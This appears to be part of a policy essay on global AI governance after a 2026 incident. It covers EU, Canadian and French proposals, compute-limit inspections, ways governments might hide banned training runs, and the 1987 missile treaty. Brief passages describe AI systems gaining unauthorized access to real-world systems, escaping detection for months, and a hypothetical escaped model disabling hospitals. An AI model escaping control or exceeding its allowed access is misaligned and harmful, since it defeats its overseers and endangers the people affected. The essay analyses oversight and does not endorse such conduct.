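A hotline also depends on what companies notice. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN panel brief, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the hotline had existed in May, the US government would probably have had nothing to report for two months. The hotline would work better if both governments also required their developers to monitor models and report escapes.

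### Europe, Canada and other countries

The EU has few frontier developers of its own to protect. In her annual address on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology to benefit most from it. She called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading American developers together to discuss the risks (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). A week later, European Council President António Costa asked for global rules with a "central role" for the UN (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026).

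The EU renewed its push after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a global pact more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss a pact with Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, was pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

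The new Congress could pass a domestic law, but it can't make Trump accept a treaty he opposes. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. Other governments would also find it hard to use the G20 to reach an agreement without him, since he is hosting its 2026 summit.

Countries without frontier developers have asked for more than the summits gave them. On the day of Trump's speech, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, published a joint statement. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) quotes the statement's warning that AI systems had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models reach certain abilities. The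 word "explore" would allow long delays, but most earlier statements didn't include verification at all.

France has a different priority. President Macron proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that nobody has to depend on the United States or China (iNews24's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날* (2026)). That might make Europe more independent, but it would add another competitor to the AI race, and the model would be available to everyone, including criminals.

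Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, an international body that he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board's recommendations don't legally bind its members, who apply them through their own laws and regulators. A similar technology board could start without a treaty, and the United States could join later. But many governments would need to pass laws before they could carry out its advice, because they don't have the legal powers over frontier developers that regulators already had over banks when the Financial Stability Board began.

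Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he was working with other countries on the plan for a global tech stability board, though he suggested that Canada wasn't leading it. On 3 December, when the board still didn't exist, he said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### What a limit would count

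UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in Geneva for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript. The verification method would depend on what governments decided to count.

A limit on chips would be the easiest to check because chips are physical objects and only a few factories make the most advanced ones. A limit on computation would cap how much work those chips do in a given period. A limit on training runs would cap the size of any single run. European and Californian law already set compute thresholds for training runs, but developers are allowed to exceed them.

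Rough arithmetic gives the size of the site inspectors would be looking for. Suppose governments banned training runs above 10^26 operations. An advanced chip from the early 2020s can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. A run at that limit would need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million hours on one chip. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need around 32,000 chips. With cooling, each might use 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes.

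An inspection system might then work like this:

1. Each government declares every large data centre on its territory and the number of advanced chips inside.
2. Other governments look for undeclared sites with satellites, which can pick up large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.
3. Inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and match their serial numbers with the factories' sales records.
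4. They examine logs of what the chips have been doing.
5. They repeat small parts of a declared training run to check that the logs are honest.

The last step comes from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer gives inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors recompute short stretches of it. If the record is false, the results won't match the snapshots.

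### What a government could hide

Outside observers can tell from a site's electricity use that its chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government could also split a banned training run across ten sites. Each would have about 3,200 chips and draw 4.5 megawatts, so it would look like an ordinary data centre.

But splitting a run across sites makes it more likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of visiting any declared site in a given month, and would recognise a banned run if they saw it. A three-month run at one site has a 14% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95^3). If the developer spreads it over ten sites for the same three months, the chance rises to 79% (1 − 0.95^30). Random visits are therefore quite effective against a run divided among declared sites, but they can't detect a run at an undeclared site.

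The limit becomes easier to evade as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only about 10^25 in two years. A cheater could then do the banned training run on about 3,600 chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which has the same drawbacks as lowering a compute threshold.

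Inspection would expose secrets too, and the more reliable methods would expose more of them.

| What the limit counts | What inspectors could observe | What a government could hide | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers, chips in place | Smuggled chips, undeclared sites | Locations and size of data centres |
| Total computation | Electricity use, chip logs | Work on undeclared chips, false logs | Customers' activity, military workloads |
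| Training runs | Records and repeated samples of a run | Split runs, training labelled as other work | Weights, training data and methods |

Repeating part of a training run requires access to the model's weights. China has reportedly refused to give such access, and the United States would be unlikely to let Chinese officials examine Anthropic's weights either. Anthropic had already redacted METR's report to keep research details from competitors.

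The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024) describes a gentler proposal. It is based on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Each side would tell the other what its models could do without handing over the models. This protects the weights and could prevent unwelcome surprises, but it relies on honest test results, and a government could leave out a dangerous model it had trained in secret.

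A sealed room in the host country might protect secrets better. Inspectors would rerun the samples on equipment there, and only a "yes" or "no" would leave the room. Each side would still have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the equipment, which is difficult when both have skilled hackers.

### The missile inspections of 1987

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed in a 1987 treaty to let each other inspect their missile sites. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

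Besides reading declarations, the inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched crews destroy them and made visits at short notice. The United States also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviets still made a legal long-range missile that resembled a banned one. They checked vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile and could X-ray some of the cargo. The two sides agreed in advance on what the equipment could show, so the Americans could identify a missile without learning how to build it.

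This is encouraging for AI, because it shows that enemies can design an inspection that answers one question and protects other secrets. But several features of the missile treaty would be hard to copy:

- It banned a whole class of weapon, so a single missile was proof of cheating. Nobody proposes banning advanced chips, so AI inspectors would have to judge how people were using them.
- A missile can't be copied. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it at a site that inspectors have never seen.
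- The missiles belonged to two governments. Private companies own most frontier models, and many of their data centres also serve thousands of other customers.
- Missiles changed slowly. The two countries took three years to destroy theirs, and a frontier model from three years ago is now far behind.

Even the missile treaty didn't last. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

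Counting chips would most resemble the 1987 inspections. It wouldn't stop a determined government from training a dangerous model, but it would make a very large secret project riskier. It could also start without anyone handing over model weights. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to check, because inspectors would need access to companies' internal research.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

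Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that rapid global progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. They don't want a crisis, but they think one could weaken vetoes and force quick decisions. They cite precedents including the Chernobyl nuclear accident, after which governments agreed on safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter bank rules.

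The accidents of that summer allow an early test, and diplomacy clearly sped up after them. On 21 September the UN panel warned in a brief on the OpenAI incident that stopping it offered no assurance that people could control more capable systems. The joint statement by 20 countries came the next day, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman went to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The United States and China announced their incident channel within three months of the breach.

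The vetoes remained, however. Trump rejected global control the same day the 20 countries asked for it, and repeated his opposition in November. Governments agreed to talk and share information, which requires little of them, but avoided any limit on development.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments also agreed on communication before they agreed on safety rules. They adopted a convention on early notification of accidents five months after the explosion, but didn't adopt a treaty with general duties on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it took effect in 1996. By that standard, a US-China hotline within three months is fast, although it is not a treaty and covers only two countries. The lack of a common safety limit by December is weak evidence about whether governments will eventually agree on one.

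Wilkinson and colleagues could also reply that 2026 hadn't brought a real crisis. They describe events such as frozen financial markets or autonomous weapons forcing a deadly response, and nobody is known to have died in the OpenAI incident. That reply is reasonable, but it makes their argument hard to test, because if governments fail to agree after an accident, one can always say the accident was too small. The missile treaty also weakens any claim that a disaster is necessary for agreement, because no missile disaster came before it.

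A larger crisis could also make agreement harder. If an escaped Chinese model shut down American hospitals, officials in Washington might take it for an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises don't reliably produce good governance, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19.

Whether or not a crisis is necessary, they advise governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable and give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to emergencies. They also find that crises lead to better results when institutions already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency was almost 30 years old when Chernobyl exploded, and it hosted the negotiations on the notification convention. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. If a crisis came after that, governments might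 have to create a new forum before negotiating.
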